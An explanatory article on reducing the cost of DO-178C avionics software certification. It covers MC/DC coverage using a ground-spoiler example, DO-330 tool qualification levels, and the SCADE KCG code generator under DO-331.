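# Cutting the cost of DO-178C: qualified tools, model-based development and credit for formal proof

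## What DO-178C requires and why verification costs so much

Aviation authorities use DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, to judge the software in civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, finished writing it in late 2011. The European edition, ED-12C, has the same content. The applicant, meaning the company that wants approval for an aircraft or a piece of equipment, uses DO-178C to show that the software does what it should. Most of the effort goes into checking the software rather than writing it, so manufacturers have tried to use tools, models and mathematical proofs for parts of the checking.

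The standard is not law, but in practice hardly anyone uses an alternative. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, and adds that an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The FAA describes the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s position as harmonised with its own as far as practicable.

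*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the standard's reasoning, traces DO-178 from its first version in 1982 through a revision in 1985 to DO-178B, a complete rewrite from December 1992. DO-178B introduced the five assurance levels still in use, ranked by the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Level E is for software with no bearing on safety, and it carries no obligations. A separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft system assigns the level before the software work starts.

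For each level, the standard lists objectives, which are results the applicant must show. It also describes activities that would achieve them, though the applicant may plan others. *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts 71 objectives, of which 43 concern verification. Lower levels have fewer objectives.

Engineers can compute the probability that a pump or a circuit board will fail from the known failure rates of its parts. Software fails through mistakes in its design, and Rapita Systems notes that there is no agreed way to calculate a rate for those. Testing every possible input would settle the matter, but it is infeasible for real programs. The authorities therefore look at how the applicant made and checked the software, and infer confidence from that. The record is good. *Testing or Formal Verification*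 (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues at Airbus and elsewhere, 2013) reports that no fatality since 1992 had been attributed to software that implemented its requirements incorrectly. This doesn't cover cases where the requirements themselves were wrong, and the same article notes that errors in fielded systems tend to be of that kind.

### From requirements to machine code

DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, including the safety requirements, and covers everything downstream of them. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, set out four development steps:

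- From the system requirements, engineers derive high-level requirements, which state what the software must do.
- From those they design a software architecture and low-level requirements, detailed enough that a programmer can write code from them without asking anything further.
- Programmers write the source code.
- A compiler turns the source code into executable object code, the machine instructions that run on the aircraft, and engineers load it into the target computer.

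Engineers must check every product in this chain against the one above it and on its own merits. A low-level requirement, for instance, must comply with the high-level requirements and trace back to them. It must also be accurate, consistent and verifiable, suit the target computer, conform to the project's written standards and use a sound algorithm. Engineers check requirements, architecture and source code by review, in which somebody reads the item and judges it, or by analysis, which is repeatable. Testing is the standard method for object code.

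### One small function at level A

In an invented example, a flight-control computer contains a function that decides whether the ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wing after touchdown to reduce lift, may extend. The high-level requirement is that they may extend only when the aircraft is on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle. The more exact low-level requirement is that the function returns true when the load on the left or right main wheel exceeds a threshold and the lever angle is below a limit, and false otherwise. The code is perhaps two lines of C.

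Those two lines require a lot of reading. One engineer compares the high-level requirement with the system requirement. Another compares the low-level requirement with the high-level one. A third checks the code against the low-level requirement, the architecture and the coding standard. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues describe these reviews in Airbus's older process for level A, where engineers wrote low-level requirements in informal pseudo-code for every C function or assembly routine.

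Engineers then write tests, which they must derive from the requirements and not from the code. In Airbus's older process, a tester read the pseudo-code afresh, divided the possible inputs into classes that should behave alike, picked values from each class and worked out by hand what the function should return. The tests ran on the target hardware. Because the expected values depended on one person's reading of an informal text, colleagues reviewed that reading, as well as the test scripts. Engineers also tested the integrated software to check the object code against the high-level requirements.

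Some of the tests, called robustness tests, must use inputs outside the normal range. For the spoiler function, they would cover a negative wheel load, a lever angle beyond the lever's physical travel, and a sensor value that is not a number. A programmer can write the lever condition as "angle is less than the limit" or as "it is not the case that angle is at least the limit". The two are equivalent for ordinary numbers, but under the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic, any such comparison with a not-a-number value is false. If a dead sensor produces that value, the first version keeps the spoilers down and the second treats the levers as idle.

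#### How much testing is enough

After the tests pass, the applicant must still show that there were enough of them. The first check is that every requirement has tests. The second is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code's structure those tests exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why the second check is needed: tests derived from requirements can confirm that the intended functions work, but they cannot reveal code that no requirement called for. If a programmer had left a maintenance shortcut in the spoiler function, for example, no requirement would mention it and no test would run it. Coverage analysis would show that the tests never ran that code. Engineers must then find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Any test they add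 must also be based on a requirement.

The coverage required depends on the software level. At levels A, B and C, the tests must execute every statement. At A and B, they must also drive every decision (a complete true-or-false expression, such as the spoiler rule) to both outcomes. Only at level A must they also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome independently of the others.

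The spoiler rule has three conditions. Call them A (left wheel loaded), B (right wheel loaded) and C (levers at idle); the decision is then "(A or B) and C". Two tests, one with all three true and one with all three false, drive the decision both ways and give each condition both values, as Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* points out for the same expression. They prove very little. A function that ignored the wheels altogether and looked only at the levers would pass both, and would allow the spoilers to extend in flight whenever the pilot closed the throttles. MC/DC needs at least one test more than there are conditions, so four here:

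| Test | A: left wheel loaded | B: right wheel loaded | C: levers at idle | Spoilers may extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | true | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in A, and the result changes. The same is true of tests 2 and 3 for B, and of tests 1 and 4 for C. The function that ignores the wheels now fails test 3. Testing every combination of three conditions would take only eight tests, but that number doubles with each added condition, while the MC/DC minimum grows by one.

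The four tests can still miss a serious mistake. Suppose the programmer wrote an exclusive "or", which is true only when exactly one wheel carries load. All four tests would pass and MC/DC would be complete, but the spoilers would stay down once both wheels were on the runway. A tester working from the requirement would catch this, because they would almost certainly include the ordinary case of a landing on both wheels. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure of testing, not a way of testing, and they think the common phrase "MC/DC testing" does harm.

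In *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report an industry survey in which many respondents found the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Hayhurst and Veerhusen attribute some of the difficulty to how little had been written about it.

Level A also requires applicants to trace object code back to source code and verify any object code that does not trace. A compiler can generate instructions that correspond to nothing in the source, and coverage measured on the source code would not show them. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes this analysis as a long-standing difficulty because of a lack of tools.

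#### What a change sets off

Suppose the engineers decide that wheel load alone is too unreliable when the aircraft bounces, and add a fourth condition on wheel speed. When approved software changes, the FAA expects the applicant to do a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change affects and what verification it needs, and then to carry out that verification.

For the spoiler function, nearly the whole sequence starts over. Engineers rewrite both levels of requirements, then review them and the new code. They work out new expected values, now with at least five tests for MC/DC, have colleagues review them, and explain any gap in coverage. At level A they also revisit the trace from source to object code. Tools compile the code, run the tests and measure the coverage, but Brahmi and colleagues describe the largest part of the older Airbus process as hand-crafted and dependent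 on human expertise. An aircraft stays in service for decades and its software changes many times, so a company pays for the manual steps repeatedly, and a method that is no cheaper than testing on the first release may still pay for itself by the third or fourth.

### The cost figures and where they come from

The usual figures for verification's share of the cost are statements by practitioners. None of them comes with accounts that an outsider could check.

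Two estimates of verification's share of the cost come from a 2018 paper by Brahmi and colleagues, who worked at Airbus and its contractors. Their introduction attributes more than half of the overall cost of avionics software development to verification. Later, discussing the older processes, they write that the share is steadily growing and has reached about 70%. They give no breakdown for either figure and do not say whether, for example, fixing the errors that a test finds counts as verification or as development. A high figure also helped their argument for a more automated process. But they were well placed to know, and nothing in the routine described above makes 70% hard to believe.

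Moy and Ledinot write that projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development activities. They cite a passage on software-intensive systems on page 77 of a 2011 NASA call for research proposals. A ratio of seven to one would put verification at nearly 88% of the total, whereas Airbus's figure of 70% implies a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The NASA figure is best read as an anecdotal worst case, because "up to" gives only the top of the range and the call was written to explain why a problem deserves funding, not to study costs.

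Any estimate of savings depends on the share of total cost attributed to verification. No technique yet applies to all verification work, but one that halved all of that effort would cut the total by about a quarter if verification were half the cost, by 35% at Airbus's figure and by 44% at the NASA ratio.

### Certification credit, and what changed in 2011

Proving a function correct saves an applicant nothing if the authority still requires the tests. To drop or reduce the usual work, the applicant needs certification credit, which is the authority's acceptance that an activity, tool or proof satisfies an objective. The applicant proposes this at the outset in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which the authority examines in the first of typically four reviews. Rapita Systems warn that changing the verification method after that review means renegotiating with the authority,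 which may add cost and delay. A new technique is therefore a commercial risk as well as a technical one, because the company has to commit to it before writing any code.

Under DO-178B that risk was considerable for formal methods, which combine a model whose meaning is mathematically exact with an analysis that establishes properties of it. The 1992 text mentioned them briefly as a possible alternative, while many of its verification objectives referred explicitly to tests. Joyce (2011), a member of the subgroup that drafted the new guidance, says in the talk *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* that the burden of persuading the authority therefore fell entirely on the applicant. One user complained to the standards bodies that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project. Airbus did obtain credit for proofs on the A380, but by Joyce's account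 persuading the authorities was not trivial. Each applicant had to make its own case, with no assurance that the authority would accept it because it had accepted an earlier one.

The committee that produced DO-178C met from March 2005 to November 2011. Its instructions were to stay compatible with DO-178B where it could, and the core text changed little. The larger changes are in the companion documents. DO-330 covers tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool deserves trust for a stated use when nobody will check its output again, and it grades the evidence by what the tool's errors could do. It stands on its own, so that developers of hardware or whole systems, and other industries, can use it without DO-178C. DO-331, on models, and DO-333, on formal methods, are supplements, and an applicant can use them only together with the core standard. As RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards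 Documents & Training* puts it, they add, modify or delete content of the core document for their particular technology. DO-331 thereby gives rules for models that serve as requirements or design, and DO-333 replaces the structural coverage objectives, which make no sense for a proof, with others. (A third supplement, DO-332, deals with object-oriented programming.)

DO-333 did not abolish testing. Brown and colleagues, writing while the supplement was still in draft, expected tests to remain mandatory and to be the primary means of verifying object code. The new documents also did not oblige anyone to change. The FAA still lets a company with established DO-178B processes use them on new projects, provided among other things that the processes have no known deficiencies and have already been used on a certified product at the same level or higher. The company can use models or formal methods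 on that basis only if the FAA accepted those particular processes on an earlier project.

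## How a software tool is qualified under DO-330

DO-178C defines when a tool needs qualification, and its companion DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations*, explains how to qualify it. A tool needs qualification if it both eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and produces output that nobody verifies. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a vendor of testing tools, quotes DO-178C on the purpose of qualification, which is that the tool should provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces. The standard of comparison is therefore the manual process, including the mistakes that engineers make in it.

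A compiler fault could put an error straight into the aircraft. Applicants still usually leave compilers unqualified because they test the resulting object code, as Ibrahim and Durak note in their survey *State of the Art in Software Tool Qualification with DO-330* (2021). An applicant can also leave a code generator unqualified, and review and test its output as if a programmer had written it, but then gets less credit. Pothon, a consultant on the standards, explains in *Dissimilar tools* (2015) that an applicant cannot use an unqualified generator to justify any reduction in testing.

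### Three criteria and five levels

How much evidence a tool needs depends on what the applicant does with its result. DO-178C sets three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates verification and could fail to detect an error, and the applicant also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some other verification process, or a development process that could affect the airborne software.
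- Criterion 3: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the applicant claims nothing beyond the process that the tool automates.

The criterion and the software's assurance level together give the tool qualification level, or TQL. TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| What the applicant does with the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: flies its output | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
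| Criterion 2: also drops other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: claims only the automated check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The team could draw the logic of the level A spoiler function as a model and use a code generator to turn the model into C. The generated code would be part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 would apply and the generator would need TQL-1. KCG, which is sold with the SCADE modelling tools, is one such generator.

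A coverage analyser reports whether the tests achieved MC/DC. It contributes nothing to the flight software's function, but it could report full coverage when the tests had left a gap. The team relies on it only for the coverage objective, so it falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. Rapita Systems puts its verification tools in this class, for software up to level A.

The team might also have an analyser that searches source code for comparisons that go wrong when a sensor value is not a number (NaN). If its report replaces only the part of the code review that looks for such faults, criterion 3 applies and the analyser again needs TQL-5. If the team also uses the report to justify omitting robustness tests with NaN values, criterion 2 applies and the same version of the analyser needs TQL-4.

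*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains the difference by describing DO-178C's checks as a series of filters, in which a later one can catch an error that an earlier one missed. If the coverage analyser is wrong, the reviews and the tests against the requirements are still in place. But if the team has dropped the tests that match the not-a-number analyser and that analyser is wrong, the team has also lost its best remaining chance of finding the fault. DO-178B classed both uses as "verification tools". Under DO-178C, the distinction matters only at levels A and B, because criterion 2 leads to TQL-5 at the lower levels anyway.

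An applicant who wants the criterion 2 credit but lacks the evidence for TQL-4 can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep running the tests that the credit would have let it drop. If the tool is commercial, the applicant can also produce the missing evidence itself. Pothon describes a slower route, in which the applicant starts at TQL-5 and records what the tests find. If they never find an error, the record may support dropping them and moving the tool up to TQL-4. An authority would have reason to examine that record carefully, since the tests may have found no errors because they were weak.

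### The work and who does it

DO-330 divides the work between the tool user (the team that builds the flight software) and the tool developer (often an outside vendor). The user first declares the tool in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, stating which process it will replace and what credit is claimed. The user then writes the tool operational requirements, which describe what the project needs from the tool. These need to cover only the functions the project relies on.

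For the coverage analyser, one operational requirement might be that it reports MC/DC as incomplete whenever the tests fail to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. The user installs the analyser on the machines the project will use and tests it there. A simple trial would give it the spoiler rule with two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, and check that it reports a gap. A second trial would use the four tests that satisfy MC/DC and check that it reports no gap. The first trial matters more for safety, because if the analyser wrongly reported full coverage, the user would stop looking for missing tests.

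Because the operational requirements may be wrong, the user must review whether they are complete and relevant to the credit claimed. The user must also run the tool to confirm that it meets the project's needs, including any that nobody wrote down. DO-330 calls this validation. DO-178C has no equivalent for flight software because systems engineers validate its requirements.

The user also records and archives the exact tool version and its environment, and quality assurance staff confirm that the work followed the approved plans. The user must also check whether any of the tool's known problems affects the operational requirements, a task that is new since DO-178B and applies at every level. The results then go to the authority in a tool accomplishment summary.

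At TQL-5, that is nearly all that is required. Pothon stresses that a user can qualify a tool at this level without any data from the vendor, although he admits that analysing known problems may then be difficult. From TQL-4 upwards, somebody must also show how the developer built and checked the tool. The counts in the table below come from Zhou, Chen and Zhang's *Airborne software tool qualification analysis and application based on DO-330* (2023), and the last column condenses Ibrahim and Durak's summary. For "independent" objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

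| Level | Objectives | Independent | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQL-5 | 14 | 2 | Operational requirements, tests in the user's environment, basic records |
| TQL-4 | 38 | 2 | Requirements for the whole tool, development and verification plans, tests against those requirements |
| TQL-3 | 70 | 5 | Low-level requirements, written standards, statement coverage |
| TQL-2 | 74 | 22 | More independent checking, decision coverage |
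| TQL-1 | 76 | 35 | Still more independence, MC/DC, verification of external components |

At TQL-1, the developer treats the tool almost as flight software and has to meet 76 objectives, compared with 71 in DO-178C. For a code generator, the requirements must state every rule for translating a model into code. Reviewers check the rules, and tests check that the generator follows them. The tests must reach MC/DC on the generator's own code and exercise the outside routines it calls, such as those for handling files or allocating memory. Unlike with flight software, DO-330 doesn't require the developer to trace the tool's object code back to its source.

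When a tool is at TQL-1 to TQL-4, a second tool used to build or check it can need qualification too. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS), a discussion group on the standards, confirms that this applies where nobody verifies the second tool's output. A second tool that could insert an error into the first needs the same level as the first, while one that could only miss an error needs TQL-5. The rule doesn't apply to tools used to make TQL-5 tools, so the chain of qualification ends there.

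Commercial tools fit this scheme poorly, because the vendor wrote the tool before any user had stated requirements. DO-330 therefore lets the vendor write general operational requirements and verify the tool against them. The user adds whatever is specific to the project and does the validation. Vendors sell kits to help with qualification. LDRA's kit contains template plans and requirements, test cases with expected results and a draft accomplishment summary. Rapita Systems advise customers to check which features a kit covers, since vendors generally don't qualify all of a tool's features. No kit completes qualification by itself. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* states that the kit does not "prequalify" a tool and that the user is ultimately responsible.

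### An in-house test tool for a weather radar

Zhou and colleagues, of two avionics organisations in Wuxi, China, describe how a team qualified a tool it had written itself. The flight software was level C and ran in the transceiver of a weather radar for a large aircraft. The tool replaced manual testing of the software's fibre-optic communication functions by sending test data over an Ethernet bus and capturing what came back. Nobody checked the tool's output directly, so it needed qualification. Zhou and colleagues assign it to criterion 2, but the reason they give, that it might fail to detect an error, fits criterion 3 better. At level C both criteria lead to TQL-5. At level A, criterion 2 would have required TQL-4, which has nearly three times as many objectives.

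The team wrote a qualification plan and submitted it to the customer and the authority as part of the first certification review. They derived the tool's operational requirements from the radar's system requirements, software requirements and interface documents, and included installation, failure modes and abnormal inputs. Scripts ran the tests and people reviewed the results. The team also planned an analysis to show that standard Windows library functions the tool did not use could not put wrong information into its files, directly or through what the screen showed the user.

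Some of this went beyond the minimum. The team produced an architecture, although TQL-5 has no objectives for the tool's design, and put some records under change control unnecessarily. Even the separate plan may have been optional. FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) points out that one passage of DO-330 requests a plan only for TQL-1 to TQL-4, while one of its tables implies otherwise. A team without a vendor's kit or much precedent may well find it cheaper to write an extra document than to argue that it isn't necessary.

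The qualification was still under way when Zhou and colleagues published, with the accomplishment summary due at the fourth and last review. Their case shows that a project team can do the work itself, but they don't report how many hours it took.

### Where the cost falls

Independent figures for the effort of qualifying a tool, in hours or money, are hard to find. Ibrahim and Durak quote a 2020 text by Martin Heininger, who estimates that qualification at TQL-4 or above takes three to ten times the effort of TQL-5. Zhou and colleagues repeat the range, citing Ibrahim and Durak, so both papers rely on one practitioner's estimate, and neither adds a measurement. TQL-4 has 2.7 times as many objectives as TQL-5, and TQL-1 has 5.4 times as many. These ratios make the range believable but don't confirm it, because archiving a tool counts as one objective, the same as reaching MC/DC on an entire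 code generator.

Qualifying a code generator takes a significant effort, similar to that for the flight software itself, according to Pothon, who gives no figure. A vendor can spread the cost over many customers, but a company that builds a generator for its own use cannot. Ibrahim and Durak say that for this reason companies mostly leave development tools unqualified and qualify cheaper verification tools to check the output.

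Qualification is also a recurring cost, because it applies to a stated use in a stated environment and each project must claim it afresh. If the tool, its qualification level, its requirements and its environment are all unchanged, the applicant can reuse the earlier evidence. If only the environment changes, such as when the user moves to a new workstation, the user must show that the vendor's test environment still represents it and reconsider the user-side tests. If the tool itself changes, someone must analyze the changes and verify the affected parts again. A team that wants a vendor's bug fix mid-project must therefore weigh the fix against the cost of requalifying.

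Ibrahim and Durak note that the car and railway standards accept tools already certified by a body such as TÜV SÜD, at least for less demanding uses, whereas DO-330 gives no credit for such certificates. They consider this too strict for a tool that does the same job everywhere, such as a coding-rule checker. FAS's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) records drone makers' concern that qualification limits the use of helpful tools and holds back innovation. The argument for the strict rule is that whether a tool works correctly can depend on where it is used. For example, a coverage analyser that works with one compiler's extensions to C may misread another's.

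At Airbus's scale, the number of settings became a problem. Brahmi and colleagues describe a "combinatorial explosion" of contexts, each a combination of tool options, processor, operating system and libraries. To take invented figures, a single tool with four sets of options, three kinds of host machine and two versions has 24 contexts, and 15 such tools have 360. In the older processes, engineers had to document and maintain each context and repeat the qualification procedures in it, many of them at least partly by hand. Because aircraft stay in service so long, Airbus also had to keep obsolete computers running, emulate them, or pay for a migration.

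Airbus gave the job to Optimases, the program that already managed its builds and verification runs. When a project needs a qualified tool with certain options on a certain machine, Optimases checks whether the tool is already qualified for that combination and, if not, runs the qualification tests immediately. Projects can therefore use a mixed pool of computers instead of a few preserved ones. Brahmi and colleagues report "significant savings" in qualification costs but give no figure. The savings come from automating the repeated test runs. Engineers must still write the operational requirements and the tests once, with expected results that a program can compare with the actual ones.

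### One fault in every product

Qualification can be criticised because, at the levels where it costs most, it mainly examines how people built the tool. By Zhou and colleagues' count, only 11 of the 76 objectives at TQL-1 concern tests of the finished tool or its use in the operational environment. The other 65 deal with plans, requirements, design, code, the quality of the tests, and records. The defence, as for flight software, is that nobody can test a code generator on every model it might receive. The weakness at TQL-5 is that DO-330 requires no development evidence, so confidence rests on however many trials the user thought to run.

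The objection is more serious when one fault can reach many products. Suppose a code generator translates every "less than" in a model as "not at least", the form that makes the spoiler function treat the levers as idle when a sensor fails. The rule could pass review, and it could pass most tests because they use ordinary numbers. A programmer might make this mistake in one function, but the generator would make it in every function that contains the comparison, on every aircraft whose supplier uses that generator.

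Many tool faults do not endanger the aircraft. Pothon's 2015 paper lists several: the code generator crashes and produces nothing, the compiler rejects its output, or the code contains a bad comment or wastes memory. A fault is dangerous only if it makes the code differ from the model and no later step detects it.

In one such later step, the applicant still tests the finished object code against the high-level requirements. These tests would expose the spoiler fault only if they included a failed sensor. This is also why relying on a tool to replace robustness tests is a bigger step than relying on one to replace a code review.

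The required analysis of known problems helps only with faults that somebody has already found, perhaps in an aircraft. Rapita Systems' *RVS tool qualification for DO-178 B/C and ISO 26262 projects* warns customers that the company's qualified software "may still include bugs". Because a tool repeats its mistakes, once one customer reports the bad comparison, every other customer can search its own code for the same pattern, which nobody can do for the scattered mistakes of individual programmers.

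A diverse check can catch unknown faults. In one of Pothon's examples, an unqualified generator produces the flight code, a second generator produces another version from the same model, and a checker compares the two. The second generator and the checker need only TQL-5, because they could miss an error but not insert one, provided the applicant claims credit only for verifying the source code. To make a shared fault unlikely, the two generators must be developed separately or use different technical approaches, and they must have no common libraries. Pothon presents this as his own opinion, since FAS discussed the topic and could not agree. Both generators follow the same operational requirements, so a mistake in those requirements would appear in both versions and the checker would find no difference.

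When a tool produces proofs, checking the proof avoids the need for a second complete tool. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues tried this in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* with Kind 2, a program that determines whether a model can ever violate a stated property. Kind 2 wrote its proof into a certificate for a separate, qualified proof checker to verify. If a fault in Kind 2 leads to a wrong conclusion, the certificate should fail the check, so the applicant has to trust only the proof checker. NASA's project page for this work, *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, describes the qualification of Kind 2 as simulated, so the study did not establish whether an authority would accept a qualified proof checker in place of a qualified model checker.

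## SCADE and its qualified code generator

SCADE Suite is a commercial toolset in which engineers design control software as diagrams. Its code generator, KCG, turns the diagrams into C or Ada, and the vendor supplies the evidence that a user needs to qualify KCG at TQL-1. Esterel Technologies, a French company now owned by Ansys, developed SCADE with manufacturers of critical systems. Ansys' user handbook, *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023), lists Airbus flight controls, Pratt & Whitney engine controls, nuclear safety systems and railway switching among SCADE's applications. In *The SCADE Certification Kits*, Dion (2013), who was Esterel's chief technology officer, counted 53 aviation programmes that had used the tools under DO-178B. Thirty were certified and 23 were still working towards certification, mostly for level A software.

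*Efficient Development of Airborne Software with SCADE Suite* (Camus and Dion, 2003), a white paper from the same company, attributes the cost of traditional development to rewriting the same behaviour at every step from system requirements to code, and to checking each version against the last. With SCADE, the diagram serves as the low-level requirements, and KCG generates the code from it. If the certification authority accepts KCG, nobody has to check the code against the diagram.

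### From diagram to code

The language behind SCADE's diagrams is called Scade and descends from two research languages, Esterel and Lustre. Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues described Lustre in 1991. A Scade program runs in cycles. In each cycle it reads its inputs, computes every output, sends the outputs and waits for the next cycle. The inputs cannot change while it computes.

Boxes in a SCADE diagram compute values, and wires carry the values between them. A box can contain a smaller diagram, and engineers can add state machines for software that behaves differently in different modes, such as take-off and landing. Boxes affect each other only through wires, so two boxes with no wire between them can run in either order. The same sequence of inputs always produces the same sequence of outputs. Hand-written software doesn't guarantee this, because its result can depend on which of two tasks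 finishes first.

The ground spoiler function needs a reliable signal that a wheel carries load, and the raw signal flickers when the aircraft bounces. One remedy is to accept the signal only after it has been true for three cycles in a row. Ansys uses a block of this kind, called a Confirmator, as an example. In textual Scade, a simple version takes two equations:

```
count     = if signal then (0 -> pre count) + 1 else 0;
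confirmed = count >= threshold;
```

"pre count" means the value of count in the previous cycle, and "0 ->" supplies a value for the first cycle, which has no previous one. If the engineer omits "0 ->", SCADE's checker reports an error and KCG produces no code. In C, a program with an uninitialised variable may still compile and pass its tests.

The simple version has a flaw. If the signal stays true, the count keeps rising, and at 100 cycles a second a 32-bit integer would overflow after about 248 days. Ansys' version therefore stops counting once it has confirmed the signal. This creates a loop, since the confirmation depends on the count and the count now depends on the confirmation. SCADE rejects a loop like that unless the engineer puts a delay in it, so that the counter uses the confirmation from the previous cycle. With the variables renamed and the counter written out in place, the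 C for this version comes to:

```
if (!(was_confirmed && signal)) {
    count = signal ? count + 1 : 0;
}
confirmed = (count >= threshold);
was_confirmed = confirmed;
```

Both count and was_confirmed keep their values from one cycle to the next. With a threshold of three, a bouncing wheel gives this result:

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel loaded | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
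| Count | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Confirmed | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

KCG's actual output is longer and includes comments naming the box each passage came from. The code is deliberately plain, with a fixed amount of memory, a fixed maximum number of iterations for each loop, and no recursion or arithmetic on memory addresses. Execution time therefore has an upper bound, and the compiler has to handle only a small set of regular patterns.

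### What DO-331 requires of a model

DO-331, the supplement on models, distinguishes specification models from design models. A specification model expresses high-level requirements and leaves the implementation open. A design model sets out low-level requirements, architecture, algorithms or internal data. A specification model of the wheel signal would specify only how long the load must last. The Confirmator is a design model because it prescribes a counter and a delay, and SCADE models are usually design models. Ansys notes that DO-331 does not allow a model to be both, and that a complete set of requirements must exist above and outside the model.

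Without requirements from outside the model, a team could simulate its model and adopt the outputs as the expected results. A Confirmator that waited for 30 cycles instead of three would then pass every test. Under DO-178B, high-level and low-level requirements were less sharply separated. Camus and Dion described one global model in which elements written as high-level requirements also counted as low-level ones, although they wanted those elements checked against the system requirements.

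DO-331 still lets a project skip a layer of description. In two of its examples of acceptable arrangements, the design model comes directly from system-level requirements, with no separate high-level software requirements in between. In one of these, the systems engineers draw the model themselves.

#### Credit for simulation

Engineers can simulate a SCADE model on an ordinary computer long before the flight hardware exists. DO-331 lets them use the simulation as evidence that the model complies with the requirements above it, that it is consistent and verifiable, and that its algorithms are accurate. They can't use it to show that the model is compatible with the target computer, follows the project's standards or traces to requirements, so they must show those by review or analysis.

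Claiming credit for simulation adds work for the applicant. The simulator must be qualified as a verification tool, and TQL-5 is enough for SCADE's. The applicant must also meet three additional objectives by showing that the simulation cases, procedures and results are correct. DO-331 distinguishes simulation from testing, which requires running the real object code. In Ansys' process, simulation doesn't replace any of the tests on the target.

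#### Model coverage

Model coverage shows which parts of the design model were not exercised by tests derived from the requirements above the model. It is the equivalent of structural coverage for code. DO-331 leaves the exact criteria to the applicant because modelling notations differ so much.

SCADE's coverage tool attaches a tag to each value at chosen points in the diagram and follows the tags as the simulation runs. A point counts as covered only if its tag reaches an output, since a value that affects no output has not really been tested. The strictest setting, which corresponds to MC/DC, follows separate tags for true and false and accounts for masking. For example, in the spoiler rule "(A or B) and C", when the lever condition C is false, the result is false whatever the wheel conditions A and B are, so the tags for A and B go no further.

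Ansys' handbook gives three examples of gaps. In one, the tests never made a Confirmator confirm anything, and in another they never switched a display button to its night mode. Both only required the engineers to add a test. In the third, no test reset an integrator, a block that adds up its input over time. The reset was correct behaviour, but the high-level requirements omitted the rule that a change of speed-control mode should reset the filters, so the engineers had to complete the requirements. An ordinary review could easily have missed that omission, because everything written down was correct.

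### The objectives, one by one

The table follows Ansys' account of how a team using KCG meets the objectives for source code, testing and test quality.

| Objective | What the team does when KCG generates the code |
|---|---|
| Source code complies with low-level requirements | Relies on KCG; reviews the interfaces to hand-written operators |
| Source code complies with the architecture | Relies on KCG |
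| Source code is verifiable | Relies on KCG |
| Source code conforms to standards | Relies on KCG; checks that the model stays within the limits of the compiler check |
| Source code traces to low-level requirements | Relies on KCG |
| Source code is accurate and consistent | Relies on KCG; still analyses stack use, execution time and overflow |
| Integration output is complete and correct | Reviews compiling, linking and loading, as before |
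| Parameter data files are correct and verified (two objectives) | Works as before |
| Object code complies with high-level requirements | Tests on the target |
| Object code is robust against high-level requirements | Tests on the target with abnormal inputs |
| Object code complies with low-level requirements | Reuses the high-level tests, given full model coverage |
| Object code is robust against low-level requirements | Reuses the high-level robustness tests, on the same condition |
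| Object code is compatible with the target | Tests the whole application on the hardware |
| Test procedures are correct | Reviews them |
| Test results are correct | Analyses them and explains discrepancies |
| Tests cover high-level requirements | Reviews the links between requirements and tests |
| Tests cover low-level requirements | Measures model coverage |
| Tests achieve MC/DC, decision and statement coverage (three objectives) | Infers them from model coverage |
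| Tests cover data and control coupling | Infers it inside the model; reviews and tests the boundary with other code |
| Object code that does not trace to source is verified | Analyses a sample of generated code |

The clearest saving is in the first six rows. Nobody reads the C code for the Confirmator, compares it with the diagram or checks it against a coding standard. The team only has to confirm from KCG's log that the run finished without errors. The accuracy row is a partial exception, because KCG has no information about the processor's speed or the memory available for the stack.

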